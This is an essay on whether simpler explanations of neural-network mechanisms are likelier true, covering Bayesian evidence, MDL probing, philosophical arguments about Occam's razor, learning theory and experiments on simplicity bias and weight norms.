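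When every mapping starts out equally likely and each one either fits perfectly or fails badly, the evidence for an algorithm is approximately the share of its mappings that fit. If 50 of one algorithm's 1,000 mappings fit and 5 of another's 1,000 do, the first has about ten times as much evidence.

It is not clear that the number of mappings that fit should count for so much. If a variable could be held in any of eight interchangeable neurons instead of only one, eight times as many mappings fit, and the algorithm that uses the variable gains three bits. MacKay's formula includes such a correction, multiplying the evidence by the number of equivalent settings. This is correct for the claim that the network runs the algorithm *somewhere*, but the extra three bits give no information about where.

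The XOR network studied by Méloux and colleagues, with its two rival placements of the "at least one" check, is a small example of this problem. There are six ways to place the algorithm's two checks on different neurons out of three. If the other four placements fail, the algorithm's Occam factor is 2/6, a penalty of about 1.6 bits. The two successful placements have equal likelihoods and equal priors, so each ends up with a probability of one half. Computing the integral more accurately will not separate them. That would require a prior that already favored one of the neurons, or a new experiment for which the two placements predict different results.

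### When every mapping is allowed

So far the mappings have been placements on single neurons or rotations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the mapping can be any reversible function of a layer's activations. They proved that any algorithm for a task can then be matched perfectly to any network, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as strings of text can.
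- Every layer keeps enough information to tell all inputs apart.
- In every layer, each possible output has some pattern of activations that would produce it.
- The network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network performs the task correctly.

The result depends mainly on the second and third assumptions. If a layer's activations identify the input, a sufficiently complicated mapping can look up what the algorithm would have computed from that input. If some activation pattern produces each output, the mapping can also make a swap produce the pattern that gives the answer the algorithm requires. Sutter and colleagues describe the result as an extreme form of overfitting. The second assumption holds almost surely for untrained transformers with unlimited numerical precision, but the third can fail in theory.

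The proof shows only that such a mapping exists, so they also tried to learn mappings from examples. In one task, a network receives four short vectors and outputs whether the first two match if and only if the last two do. The trained network was over 99% accurate. With rotations, the interchange score for the natural algorithm, which checks each pair and then compares the answers, dropped sharply in the third layer, apparently locating the two checks in earlier layers. With a flexible non-linear mapping, the score was nearly perfect in every layer, so it no longer indicated where the checks happen. The most complex mapping still scored over 80% on a network with random weights.

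Sutter and colleagues got starker results with language models. They tested four Pythia models, with 31 million to 410 million parameters, on completing a sentence with the right one of two names. The proposed algorithm chooses the name by checking whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. Only the two larger models learn the task, yet non-linear mappings scored 100% on all four before any training. The largest model began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer mapping was nearly perfect at every stage of its training. Rotations were nearly perfect only once that model was fully trained.

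These experiments go beyond the theorem, since the untrained models violate its last assumption. They failed for one algorithm for the vector task, which stores the first vector and computes the answer from there. Its score stayed around 50% with all three types of mapping. Further experiments suggested that the non-linear mapping was too small, so the claim about "any algorithm" means only that suitable mappings exist, and they may be hard to find.

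The Occam factor might not have caught the spurious matches. It would heavily penalize a mapping with eight layers of its own, which has a great many free parameters, but enough data can outweigh that penalty. Even a rotation of 16 neurons has 120 adjustable angles. By Schwarz's formula, fitting them to 10,000 swaps would carry a penalty of about 800 bits, while predicting 10,000 two-way outcomes correctly gains up to 10,000 bits over guessing. In the untrained models, the mapping was doing the computation that the explanation attributed to the network. Its perfect scores came from sentences held out of its training, so more data of the same kind would have kept adding to the evidence for a mechanism the network didn't have.

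This became clear when the mappings failed on test sentences with names that had not appeared in training. A Bayesian calculation would count these failures as bad predictions, but only if its data included new names.

The Occam factor could still distinguish between algorithms, because the theorem guarantees only that at least one mapping fits each algorithm. The share of mappings that fit could differ enormously between algorithms. Calculating that share requires a prior over non-linear mappings, and there is no accepted one. Restricting the search to rotations amounts to a prior that gives every other mapping a probability of zero. Sutter and colleagues advise this restriction where there is independent reason to think the network stores the relevant features as directions. They note that scores for rotations rise and fall with the model's own performance, which intuitively favours rotations,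 but admit that they have no formal argument for this intuition.

### An earlier attempt with probes

Researchers had met the same difficulty several years earlier with *probes*. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations. High accuracy was supposed to show that the network represents the property. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced *control tasks* to test this. They gave every word a random tag, the same one each time the word appeared. The network could not have learned these tags, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised them.

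Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed evaluating probes by the number of bits needed to send the correct labels to someone who already has the activations, instead of by accuracy. The first of their two methods counts the bits needed to encode the probe's weights as well as its errors. The total is an upper bound on −log₂ of the evidence, so this method is in effect an approximate evidence calculation for probes. The second is the prequential coding described earlier, with the probe as the learning program.

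The clearest result came from the lowest layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018. The probe was 93.7% accurate on real parts of speech and 96.3% accurate on the random tags, so accuracy wrongly favoured the random tags. Code length was shorter for the real labels, at 163,000 bits compared with 267,000 by the first method and 173,000 compared with 302,000 by the second. The first method also prunes neurons the probe doesn't need. It left 33 and 49 neurons in the probe's two hidden layers for the real task, compared with 214 and 137 for the random one. Across ten probe designs for this layer, accuracy favoured the random tags in eight, while code length favoured the real labels in all ten.

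They also compared ELMo with a copy whose upper layers had random weights. Across seven language tasks, the trained model nearly always gave the shorter code. The exception was in the second layer, on the task of deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing. There, the first method gave a slightly shorter code for the random model (54,300 bits against 56,800), while prequential coding gave a shorter code for the trained model.

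At best, a short code for the labels shows that a property is easy to read from the activations, not that the network uses it, which is why much of the field moved from probes to interventions. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) recast the code-length measure in explicitly Bayesian terms, and other researchers proposed reporting the whole trade-off between a probe's complexity and its accuracy. According to Sutter and colleagues, the debate about how complex a probe should be was never resolved and has returned as a debate about mappings. Some of the old remedies have returned too. In 2024, for instance, Arora and colleagues applied control tasks to interchange interventions.

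### Posteriors over explanations

There appears to be no published calculation of Bayesian evidence for rival circuits in a language model. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems in statistics, lists Bayesian methods for inferring a network's internal graph from ablations as a possible direction for future research. *Simulation-based Criticism of Complex Biological Models with Neural Evidence Estimation* (2026) notes a general obstacle, which is that the evidence is hard to compute for all but the simplest models. Very small networks are an exception because the integral becomes a sum over a list of placements, as in the XOR example. For a language model, researchers would also have to specify the probability a circuit gives to each possible output under each ablation, and most circuits are proposed without these probabilities.

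*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes extending the comparison from two candidates to a whole class of explanations. A researcher would start with a prior over the class, which could favour sparse or modular explanations, and state how probable each explanation makes the recorded activations and outputs. Bayes' rule would then give a *posterior*, a probability for every explanation in the class. The researcher would report a set of explanations that together hold, say, 95% of the probability, rather than a single circuit. The paper presents this scheme as an opportunity for future work.

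The main attraction of a posterior over explanations is that it makes non-identifiability visible. If a hundred circuits pass the tests, the posterior stays spread over all of them, whereas a search algorithm would return whichever it reached first. A simplicity prior can concentrate the posterior, but the reader can then see how much of the confidence came from the prior and how much from the experiments. If two explanations are mirror images of each other, a prior that respects the symmetry leaves them equally probable.

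The posterior can also guide the choice of the next experiment. The paper suggests selecting the interventions expected to reduce the remaining uncertainty most. If the probability is split evenly between two explanations, more swaps for which they make the same prediction will leave it split, but one swap for which they predict opposite results, each with certainty, provides one bit of information and settles the choice between them.

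## Philosophical arguments on whether simpler explanations are likelier true

Researchers can use Bayes' rule to revise a prior after an experiment, but the rule does not justify starting with a prior that favours simple explanations. Philosophers have looked for a justification for centuries. Sober (2026), in *Ockham's Razor*, reports that Isaac Newton thought simplicity was a good guide because God created the laws of nature. Modern defenders appeal instead to probability, predictive success, or efficiency in searching for the truth.

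Philosophical arguments about simplicity mostly concern sciences with noisy measurements and limited experiments. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) points out that interpretability researchers have exact observations and can intervene anywhere in a network. An argument for simplicity that relies on noise or scarce data may therefore not apply to explanations of neural networks.

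### A higher prior for simple hypotheses

In 1921 Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys proposed giving simpler equations higher prior probabilities. One argument for this is that there are infinitely many possible equations, but their probabilities can't add up to more than one. For example, fewer than a thousand of them can each have a probability above 1/1,000. So if there are only finitely many equations at each level of complexity, their probabilities must approach zero as complexity grows.

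The arithmetic is right, but it constrains only the far end of the list. A prior could give a nine-gate mechanism for XOR a probability of 1/2 and a four-gate mechanism 1/10, and still sum to one. The same reasoning shows that probabilities must approach zero along an alphabetical list, though nobody treats alphabetical order as evidence of truth.

Karl Popper objected that simpler theories are often less probable than complex ones. For example, every straight line is also a curve of the form y = a + bx + cx², with c equal to zero, so it can't be more probable that the data follow a straight line than that they follow some curve of that form. A defender of simplicity can compare the line with only the curves where c is not zero. Logic alone then doesn't settle which is more probable, and giving the line a higher prior is again an assumption.

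Sober distinguishes two principles. A *razor of silence* prefers "A" to "A and B", while a *razor of denial* prefers "A and not B" to "A and B". Suppose a researcher finds ten attention heads that contribute to a task. "These ten contribute" is at least as probable as "these ten contribute, and so does an eleventh", because the second claim implies the first. This reasoning does not support "these ten contribute and the eleventh does not". Readers usually take a circuit diagram to mean that the omitted parts don't matter, and the razor of silence doesn't justify that conclusion. The researcher can test it without relying on a prior by ablating the eleventh head, alone and together with others.

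Some philosophers treat the preference for simpler explanations as basic. Richard Swinburne calls it "an ultimate a priori epistemic principle" that simplicity is evidence for truth. The economist Charles Manski quotes this claim in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) and replies that he knows of no serious foundation for it, however one defines simplicity. E. K. Chen defends a similar principle for laws of nature, while accepting that it has no ultimate justification. Unlike a law of nature, a network's mechanism results from training, so a reasonable prior would depend on how often training produces simple mechanisms, which is an empirical question.

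Ayonrinde and Jaburi connect truth to brevity less directly. The world has regularities, and training data reflect them. A network that predicts new data well must have picked up some of these regularities, which gives it internal structure. By "structure" they mean that something can be described in fewer bits. They call the ideal account of this structure the network's *ur-explanation*, and argue that there is only one. An explanation is faithful to the extent that its intermediate values match the network's activations layer by layer.

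The thirty parity networks described earlier give a small reason to doubt that good predictions imply compressible internals. Ayonrinde and Jaburi grant that a network may have memorised some answers or rely on a collection of faulty heuristics. Their test of faithfulness also doesn't favour short explanations, since the full list of weights matches every activation exactly.

### Overfitting and prediction

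In 1994 Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober based a different argument on Akaike's work. Measurements mix a real pattern with noise, and a model with many adjustable parameters can fit both. Its fit to old data then overstates how well it will predict new data. AIC corrects for this by penalizing each adjustable parameter, and Akaike proved that the resulting score is an unbiased estimate of predictive accuracy. If two models fit equally well, we should therefore expect the one with fewer adjustable parameters to predict better.

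This is a good argument about prediction, but it doesn't show that the simpler model is true. If a real effect is tiny and there is little data, a model that leaves the effect out can be expected to predict better than one that includes it, because the estimate of the effect would be mostly noise.

In *Simplicity in Model Selection*, the philosopher John Norton argues that simplicity is a surrogate for background facts about the case at hand. For example, if a straight line predicts well how far a spring will stretch, the reason may be what physicists know about springs. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* disagrees, at least about the penalty for flexibility, which it argues is justified without assuming that the world is simple. The two positions are closer than they sound, because the penalty helps keep a model's measured error close to its true error, but only knowledge of the subject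 can suggest which models might have a low error.

A network's responses contain no noise for an explanation to fit, but a researcher who tries many explanations on a sample of swaps may still find one that fits the sample by luck. Sutter and colleagues saw something similar when their flexible mappings failed on sentences with new names.

### What learning theory proves

Statistical learning theory deals with this kind of luck. It compares a model's error on a sample with its true error, the error rate on new cases from the same source. A class of models has *uniform convergence* if, given a large enough sample, the two errors are very likely to be close for every model in the class at once, whatever the source. Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved in 1971 that this holds exactly when the class has finite *capacity*, which roughly means that its ability to fit arbitrary data is limited. Classes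 with less capacity have stronger guarantees, and *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* accepts this as a proven form of Occam's razor.

Explanations of a network suit this theory unusually well. The theory assumes that cases come independently from a single source, which is often wishful in other sciences, but an interpretability researcher can simply draw swaps at random. Suppose the researcher has fixed a list of N candidate explanations in advance. By a standard bound, the measured error of every candidate will be within ε of its true error, with probability at least 1 − δ, after

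m ≥ ln(2N/δ) / (2ε²)

swaps. If ε and δ are both 0.05, a list of 1,000 explanations requires about 2,120 swaps, and a list of a million requires about 3,500.

The formula does not include the length of the explanations. A list of short explanations can't be very long, since there are only about two million strings of 20 bits or fewer, but a thousand ten-page explanations come with the same guarantee as a thousand one-line explanations. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* makes this point about models in general, and adds that having few parameters does not ensure low capacity either. The function y = sin(ax) has only one adjustable parameter but infinite capacity, because the right choice of *a* can produce any pattern of positive and negative values at any number of suitably placed points.

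This theory doesn't explain why modern networks perform well on new data. In 2017 Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels in a set of training images with random ones, and standard networks still learned the random labels almost perfectly. Networks this flexible fall outside the classical guarantee, but when the same networks were trained on the real labels, they classified new images well.

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* finds no proof that individually simple models predict better, though popular explanations of benign interpolation assume they do. Some known bounds refer to the size of a trained network's weights, but only to define a class of networks, and the result is about that class. Others apply to a single compressed network, but they are informative only if the networks that fit the data are also compressible under a prior chosen beforehand, which is an assumption about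 the problem. The paper concludes that the word "simplicity" makes a substantive assumption look like a familiar rule of method.

The proposal to break ties between explanations has the same form. Every candidate passes every test, and the researcher picks the simplest. The classical bound treats all candidates alike, so it can't justify choosing the simplest. Even a theorem linking short explanations to success on new swaps would not justify the choice, because two explanations can predict the same results while attributing them to different steps.

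*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* discusses several ways to justify the missing step. One is to assume that the world is simple, though according to the paper this assumption is too strong to explain much. Another is to attribute the simplicity to the way people collect and organise data. A third is to limit the assumption to certain domains, such as photographs, whose statistics are far from arbitrary. This last approach seems the most promising for explanations of networks, because researchers can check a claim such as "networks of this design usually perform this task in few steps" on networks whose mechanisms they already know.

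### Fewest changes of mind

Kevin Kelly, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, defends simplicity without claiming that the simplest hypothesis is probably true. Kelly considers questions in which effects appear over time and a hypothesis is more complex if it implies more effects. Every real effect appears eventually, but waiting can never prove that none are left. An acceptable method must eventually settle on the truth, and Kelly argues that the best such method is the one that changes its answer the fewest times in the worst case.

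Suppose two researchers are counting the parts of a network that matter for some task, and have found three so far. One answers "three", and the other guesses "five". If no more parts turn up for a long time, the second researcher has to switch to three or risk being wrong forever. If a fourth part then appears, the first researcher has changed answers once and the second twice.

The advantage disappears if researchers can test every intervention. The small AND network described earlier allows only 32 swaps, so a researcher can run them all and give one answer without having to revise it. Nobody can run every intervention on a language model, so Kelly's advice is still reasonable there. But researchers can also look for hidden parts directly instead of waiting for their effects to appear, for example by removing neurons in pairs in case one is a backup for the other.

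Kelly's argument also requires that evidence can eventually show which explanation is true. If two explanations predict the same result for every possible intervention, no method is guaranteed to find the true one, and counting changes of mind gives no reason to prefer either.

### Simplicity in mechanistic explanation

Philosophers of science who study mechanisms have written little about how to trade simplicity against fit. *Are the Bayesian Information Criterion (BIC) and the Akaike Information Criterion (AIC) Applicable...?* (2024) concludes that simplicity matters for mechanistic models, and that AIC and BIC can help with some submodels of certain kinds. They are of little help for comparing whole mechanisms, because statisticians designed such criteria for curve fitting and causal modelling. The paper calls for a fundamentally different approach.

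AIC and BIC can't distinguish the two XOR formulas compared earlier, because neither has an adjustable parameter and both always give the right output. The formulas differ in their operations and how these connect, which the criteria don't measure. If an explanation of a language model includes a curve for how an attention head's influence fades with distance, AIC could still reasonably compare a two-parameter curve with a three-parameter one, but it would help only with that part of the explanation.

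*Evaluating Explanations*, a companion to Ayonrinde and Jaburi's paper, treats simplicity as one of many *explanatory virtues*, properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. It draws these virtues from four traditions in the philosophy of science. To count as mechanistic, an explanation must be falsifiable and describe a chain of causes. Among mechanistic explanations, the most important virtues are simplicity, success on new data (*fruitfulness*) and being *hard to vary*.

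Being hard to vary, an idea from the physicist David Deutsch, means that one can't easily adjust the explanation to absorb contrary evidence. *Evaluating Explanations* defines it as being at a local maximum of

log P(data|E) − k(E),

where k(E) is the complexity of the explanation E. If we measure both terms in bits, a patch that adds ten bits must make the data more than 2¹⁰, or about a thousand, times as probable to be worthwhile. With description length as k, this is the two-part code from earlier with its sign reversed, so it also depends on the choice of code.

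*Co-explanation* is how much better an explanation predicts several results together than one at a time. Suppose an explanation implies that ten swaps will either all change the output or all leave it alone, with equal probability. Each result on its own has a probability of 1/2, so if the results were independent, all ten together would have a probability of 1/1,024. The explanation gives the ten observed results a probability of 1/2, which is 512 (2^9) times higher, so its co-explanation is nine bits.

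*Evaluating Explanations* uses the virtues to rate four methods:

- **Clustering**, which groups similar inputs or activations, makes testable predictions but describes no causes, so it fails a basic requirement.
- **Sparse autoencoders** do well on accuracy and falsifiability, but their explanations may be too easy to vary. Some features have little effect on the network's output, which makes their activations in effect free parameters. Counting active features measures the number of entities, while a variant based on description length measures the length of the statement.
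- **Circuits** are falsifiable and causal, but researchers usually study them one at a time. An explanation gets no credit for using the same parts in two related tasks, and few general laws predict which circuits a network will contain.
- **Compact proofs**, which turn an explanation into a guarantee about the network's accuracy, have the most virtues. Nobody yet knows how to get informative guarantees for much larger networks.

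The virtues can conflict, and so can different kinds of simplicity. Sober's example is the debate over whether chimpanzees understand what others can see. Chimpanzees avoid reaching for food where an experimenter would notice. Sceptics say the chimpanzees have only learned rules about behaviour, which does not require them to represent anyone's mind. Their opponents answer that this takes a separate rule for each experiment, while mind reading explains them all. Both sides can therefore claim to have the simpler theory. A similar dispute over whether a network uses one mechanism for two tasks would be easier to settle, because a researcher could disable the supposed shared part and see whether the network fails at both.

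*Evaluating Explanations* mostly refers readers elsewhere for evidence that explanatory virtues indicate truth, and it calls the right measure of simplicity an open question. It therefore gives researchers a useful list of things to check, but little independent support for treating simplicity as a sign of truth. In this field, the case for fruitfulness as a sign of truth is stronger, since anyone can test an explanation on interventions that its inventors never tried.

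### Keeping every explanation that fits

Manski argues that scientists need not choose one hypothesis. The economist Milton Friedman advised choosing among equally well-supported hypotheses by simplicity and fruitfulness, while admitting that the choice was partly arbitrary. Manski objects that Friedman never explained why anyone should choose just one. The alternative is *partial identification*, in which researchers report every possibility that the data and well-supported assumptions leave open.

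Statistical imprecision shrinks as the sample grows, but an identification problem remains even with unlimited data of the same kind. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, say that only a different kind of data or a new assumption can solve an identification problem. A preference for simplicity is such an assumption. Economists often have to rely on assumptions because they can never observe, for example, how a patient would have responded to a treatment the patient didn't receive. Interpretability researchers can often get the missing data by running another experiment, so they have less justification for choosing an explanation because it is simpler.

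Dominitz and Manski describe how to make decisions that can't wait while several hypotheses are still open. Suppose an engineer wants to remove a dangerous behaviour that is too rare to trigger in tests. One explanation is that part A of the network causes it, and another is that part B does. Removing the behaviour gains 10 points, and removing either part loses 2 points through lower performance.

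| Action | Value if A is responsible | Value if B is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Remove A | 8 | −2 |
| Remove B | −2 | 8 |
| Remove both | 6 | 6 |
| Remove neither | 0 | 0 |

The engineer can rule out removing neither, because it is worse than removing both in either case. The *maximin* rule selects the action with the best worst case, which is to remove both. The *minimax-regret* rule selects the action with the smallest worst-case shortfall from the best available action. This is also to remove both, which falls short by at most 2 points, while removing only A or only B could fall short by 10.

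If the simpler explanation is that A is responsible, removing only A has a higher expected value than removing both parts only if A is more than 80% likely to be responsible. None of the arguments above supports a probability that high. But keeping both explanations can also leave the dangerous behaviour in place. If removing a part lost 6 points instead of 2, both rules would lead the engineer to leave the network alone.

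The set of explanations that fit is also infinite, because anyone can add variables that have no effect. These additions do little harm, since the resulting explanations predict the same outcome for every action and the engineer can treat them as one. Explanations that nobody has thought of are a more serious problem. Manski quotes John Stuart Mill's warning that, besides the rival hypotheses we know of, there are probably many others we are unable to conceive. Dominitz and Manski acknowledge that their methods cover only possibilities the decision maker has listed. If part C is responsible and no explanation mentions it, removing both A and B leaves the behaviour in place.

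## Evidence on whether training produces simple networks

Evidence that training usually produces networks that work in simple ways would support a prior that favours simple explanations. But most of the evidence concerns the *functions* that networks compute, meaning which output they give for each input. Different mechanisms can compute the same function, as in the rival accounts of XOR, so a network can compute a simple function in a complicated way.

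### Random weights and simple functions

*Simplicity bias* is the tendency of training, or of random weights, to yield simple functions more often than complex ones. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) measured it in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, using networks with seven binary inputs and one binary output. Seven inputs have 128 possible settings, so each function is a list of 128 zeros and ones, and there are 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) possible functions. The networks had ten layers, with 40 neurons in each hidden layer, and could express all of them. The researchers set the weights at random 100 million times and recorded the resulting function each time. They estimated each function's complexity, K, from how much a standard compression method shortened its list of outputs.

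The probability of a function fell roughly as 2^−K, where K is its complexity in bits. A function with a complexity of 20 bits was therefore about 2⁸⁰ times as likely as one with a complexity of 100 bits. But the number of functions grows as 2^K, so there are also about 2⁸⁰ times as many functions at 100 bits as at 20. The two effects cancel, so the networks were about equally likely to compute a function of any given complexity.

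With a slightly weaker bias, complex functions would together be more likely than simple ones. If the probability of a function fell as 2^(−0.9K), the 100-bit functions would together be 256 times as likely as the 20-bit functions. Mingard and colleagues weakened the bias by drawing the random weights from a distribution eight times as wide. The simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, but the networks mostly computed complex functions.

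They then trained both kinds of network on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit all 64 training answers, and picking one of these at random does no better than chance on the test. When the target function was simple, the strongly biased networks made far fewer errors than the weakly biased ones. The strongly biased networks typically learned a function simpler than the target, while the weakly biased networks learned more complex ones. Both did poorly on very complex targets, so the bias helps only when the target is fairly simple.

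The training method was a form of *gradient descent*, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the error. Mingard and colleagues could predict its results fairly well without running it. For each level of complexity, they multiplied the share of random networks at that level by the chance that the best functions at that level would fit the training data. This suggests that, to a first approximation, training selects among the functions that fit the data in proportion to how often random weights produce them.

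Networks that classify handwritten digits and small photographs showed similar patterns, but they were too large for the full calculation. The researchers expect that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 comes from other biases, which training adds.

This is good evidence that small networks are biased toward simple functions. It doesn't directly show that their mechanisms are simple, because the measured complexity depends only on the outputs. A function's probability is a sum over all the weight settings that compute it, so a simple function could be common because there are a great many complicated ways to compute it.

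### Small weights and short programs

Developers usually train networks with *weight decay*, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* proves a connection between small weights and short programs. It measures the size of a network's weights by their *norm*, here the sum of their absolute values, or of their squares or some higher power. As the Kolmogorov complexity K of a function grows, the smallest norm of any network that computes it approaches

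K / log₂ K,

in units set by the smallest nonzero weight the network can store.

One direction of the proof turns a network into a program by listing the network's nonzero weights. Specifying the position of each of N nonzero weights takes about log₂ N bits, which is where the logarithm comes from. The other direction turns a program into a network by storing the program's bits in the pattern of zero and nonzero weights in a large grid. Part of the network scans the grid and copies the program into working memory, and the rest acts as a general-purpose computer that runs it.

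The theorem requires weights of fixed precision and a *looped* network, which applies the same block of layers repeatedly and has unlimited memory. It doesn't cover networks with a fixed number of layers and limited memory. For some of those, the paper cites a 2025 result by Jacot that relates the smallest norm to the size of the smallest logic circuit approximating the same function.

The theorem also describes a limit, which the construction in the proof approaches slowly. For a program of 2²⁰ (about a million) bits, the formula gives a norm equivalent to about 52,000 of the smallest weights, but the grid in the proof would need about 387,000. Another grid might need fewer, but the theorem would still not help choose between explanations that differ by a few gates.

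A larger gap is that training may never reach the network the theorem describes, which has the smallest possible weights. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* reports that in linear regression with at least as many features as data points, gradient descent provably finds the smallest-norm solution among those that fit the data perfectly. The theorem about looped networks doesn't cover training, so it gives no such guarantee. Weight decay also can't be the whole reason that networks generalize. The same review describes experiments from 2017 in which image classifiers trained without weight decay and two other standard safeguards against overfitting did only slightly worse on new images.

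Random weights don't supply the missing step either. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* considers increasingly large looped networks with independently drawn weights. Either almost none of them has a small norm, or almost none ever produces output. The result is partial, but the pattern in Mingard's small networks doesn't automatically carry over.

Suppose training did reach the smallest norm. The network built in the proof runs the shortest program, so an explanation that described this program would be true of it. But researchers who examined such a network would find a scanner and an interpreter, and the program might be hard to read, since Kolmogorov complexity measures only a program's length, however long it takes to run. The theorem also fixes only the size of the weights, so another network with nearly the same norm could compute the function by different steps.

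### Exact solutions that training abandons

Formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules, offer a more direct test because people already know short mechanisms for many of them. The language aⁿbⁿ, for example, contains every string of a's followed by an equal number of b's. A network that reads a string one symbol at a time can predict the next symbol perfectly by adding one to a counter for every a, subtracting one for every b, and predicting the end of the string when the counter reaches zero.

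In *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks*, Lan, Geyer and colleagues (2021) looked for networks that minimise the total length of the two-part code, with the network as the hypothesis. Gradient descent can't minimise this total because it jumps as the weights change, so they used a genetic algorithm. Over 25,000 generations, the algorithm made random changes to a population of 125,000 networks and kept the better ones. For comparison, they trained ordinary *recurrent* networks, which carry a memory from one symbol to the next, in 84 configurations.

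With 500 training strings, the MDL network for aⁿbⁿ scored 100% and the best ordinary network scored 99.8%. The difference was much larger for strings of correctly matched parentheses, where the MDL network scored 100% and the best ordinary network scored 10.8%. A prediction on that task counted as correct only if the network gave every illegal symbol a probability below 0.5%. But the best ordinary network did better with only 100 training strings of equal numbers of a's, b's, c's and d's, scoring 99.8% to the MDL network's 68.6%.

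The MDL networks were small enough for Lan and colleagues to work out how they operated. For six of the tasks, the researchers proved that a network was correct on every possible input. A search that directly rewards short descriptions can therefore produce simple mechanisms.

Ordinary training gave a different result in Lan and colleagues' later aⁿbⁿ experiment, described above, which compared a hand-built network with trained ones. All were LSTMs, a common recurrent design, with a memory of three numbers. The best of 3,360 training configurations used strings with at most 21 a's, and the network it produced scored only 77.3% on a test with up to 1,500 a's. The network's memory contained a counter that leaked slightly, and at 73 a's the error became large enough that the network started to accept strings with one b too few.

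Someone who had tested this network only on strings with up to 72 a's could have explained its behavior as either exact counting or a leaky counter that is good enough for short strings. Exact counting is the simpler explanation and a useful approximation for short strings, but it is false. Inspecting the memory values or testing a longer string would have exposed the leak.

Standard penalties on large weights did not help training find the exact solution. An *L1* penalty adds up the absolute values of the weights, and an *L2* penalty adds up their squares. The hand-built network needs weights of 127 and more to hold its counter steady, so it scores far worse than the trained network under both penalties. With a light L2 penalty, for example, the best score near the hand-built network was about 37,200, compared with 42 near the trained one (lower is better). Under MDL, the best score was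 better near the hand-built network, at about 3,920 compared with 5,880 near the trained one.

The reversal occurs because, in the code for fractions described earlier, 127 takes 19 bits while 0.503 takes 41. A small weight with many digits can therefore carry a lot of information while adding almost nothing to the norm. This is one reason the theorem about weight norms requires fixed precision.

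Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, extended the comparison to six tasks. They started with networks that solved each task exactly, then used a genetic algorithm to change both the structure and the weights under different objectives. The table gives each network's length in bits before and after the MDL search, and the percentage by which each objective's final network exceeded the shortest achievable code length on test strings (0% is ideal).

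| Task | Bits before → after MDL | MDL | L1 | L2 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | 139 → 139 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 11.4% | 13.0% |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | 241 → 241 | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| Matched parentheses | 113 → 113 | 0.1% | 7.5% | 10.7% | 15.1% |
| Matched parentheses and brackets | 579 → 327 | 2.0% | 16.1% | 21.3% | 12.5% |
| Nested addition formulas | 967 → 431 | −0.4% | 1.0% | 1.4% | 7.0% |
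| Fragment of English | 870 → 414 | 2.0% | 12.6% | 21.0% | 39.4% |

(The negative figure is possible because the test strings are only a finite sample of the language.)

MDL stayed closest to the exact solution on every task but sometimes moved away from it. For parentheses and brackets, it shortened the description of the network by 252 bits and lengthened that of the training data by only 9. This reduced the total length, but the shorter network no longer matched the true probabilities. In the English task, the shorter network gave zero probability to a valid next word. Rewarding brevity can therefore replace an exact rule with a shorter approximation when the training data rarely distinguish the two.

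Abudy and colleagues also ran gradient descent from exact weights on three of the tasks, with an L1 penalty, an L2 penalty or neither. The code for the weights became 20 to 35 times as long, while the test code length stayed within about 5% of the ideal. The networks appear to have become much more complicated while their function hardly changed.

But part of the increase comes from how the weights are encoded. A weight that drifts from 1/2 to 0.503 takes 41 bits to encode instead of 9, even if the network still counts in the same way. An explanation that tolerates small errors could ignore such drift. The experiment shows that ordinary training does not preserve weights with short encodings, but not that it favors complicated mechanisms. The networks are also small and recurrent, and the researchers have not tested MDL training on transformers.

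### The precision that matters

A better measure of a network's complexity would charge only for digits that affect performance. The *local learning coefficient* does roughly this. Take a trained network and consider all nearby weight settings whose *loss*, or average error, is at most ε higher. The volume V of this region shrinks as the tolerance ε tightens, and the coefficient λ describes how fast:

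V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ,

where c is a constant. (The full formula has another factor that changes more slowly.)

Suppose a network has two weights, and moving them by x and y raises the loss by x² + y². The weights that keep this increase within a tolerance ε form a disc with area πε, so λ is 1. If the loss rises by x² instead, the second weight doesn't matter, and the acceptable weights form a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, so λ is 1/2. Dividing ε by 100 shrinks the disc's area by a factor of 100 and the strip's by a factor of 10, so specifying acceptable weights takes about 6.6 more bits for the disc and 3.3 more for the strip.

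If all *d* weights of a model matter independently, the learning coefficient λ is *d*/2, which gives the same penalty as BIC. In neural networks λ is usually lower, because many changes to the weights have little or no effect. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* proves that there is a two-part code for *n* observations whose length exceeds the ideal by about λ log *n*. The proof assumes independent observations from a source that the network can represent exactly.

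The paper then compares estimates of λ with how well real language models can be compressed. The researchers used Pythia models saved at different stages of training, with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They rounded every weight to one of a limited set of values and looked for the smallest set that kept the loss from rising by more than 0.5.

Models with a higher λ needed more values. The relationship was close to linear over a wide range of training stages, with an R² of at least 0.98 (1 would be a perfect fit), though the fits left out some stages. Replacing large weight matrices with products of smaller ones showed the same trend more loosely, and the trend flattened late in the training of the largest model. Removing attention heads gave results too irregular to compare with λ.

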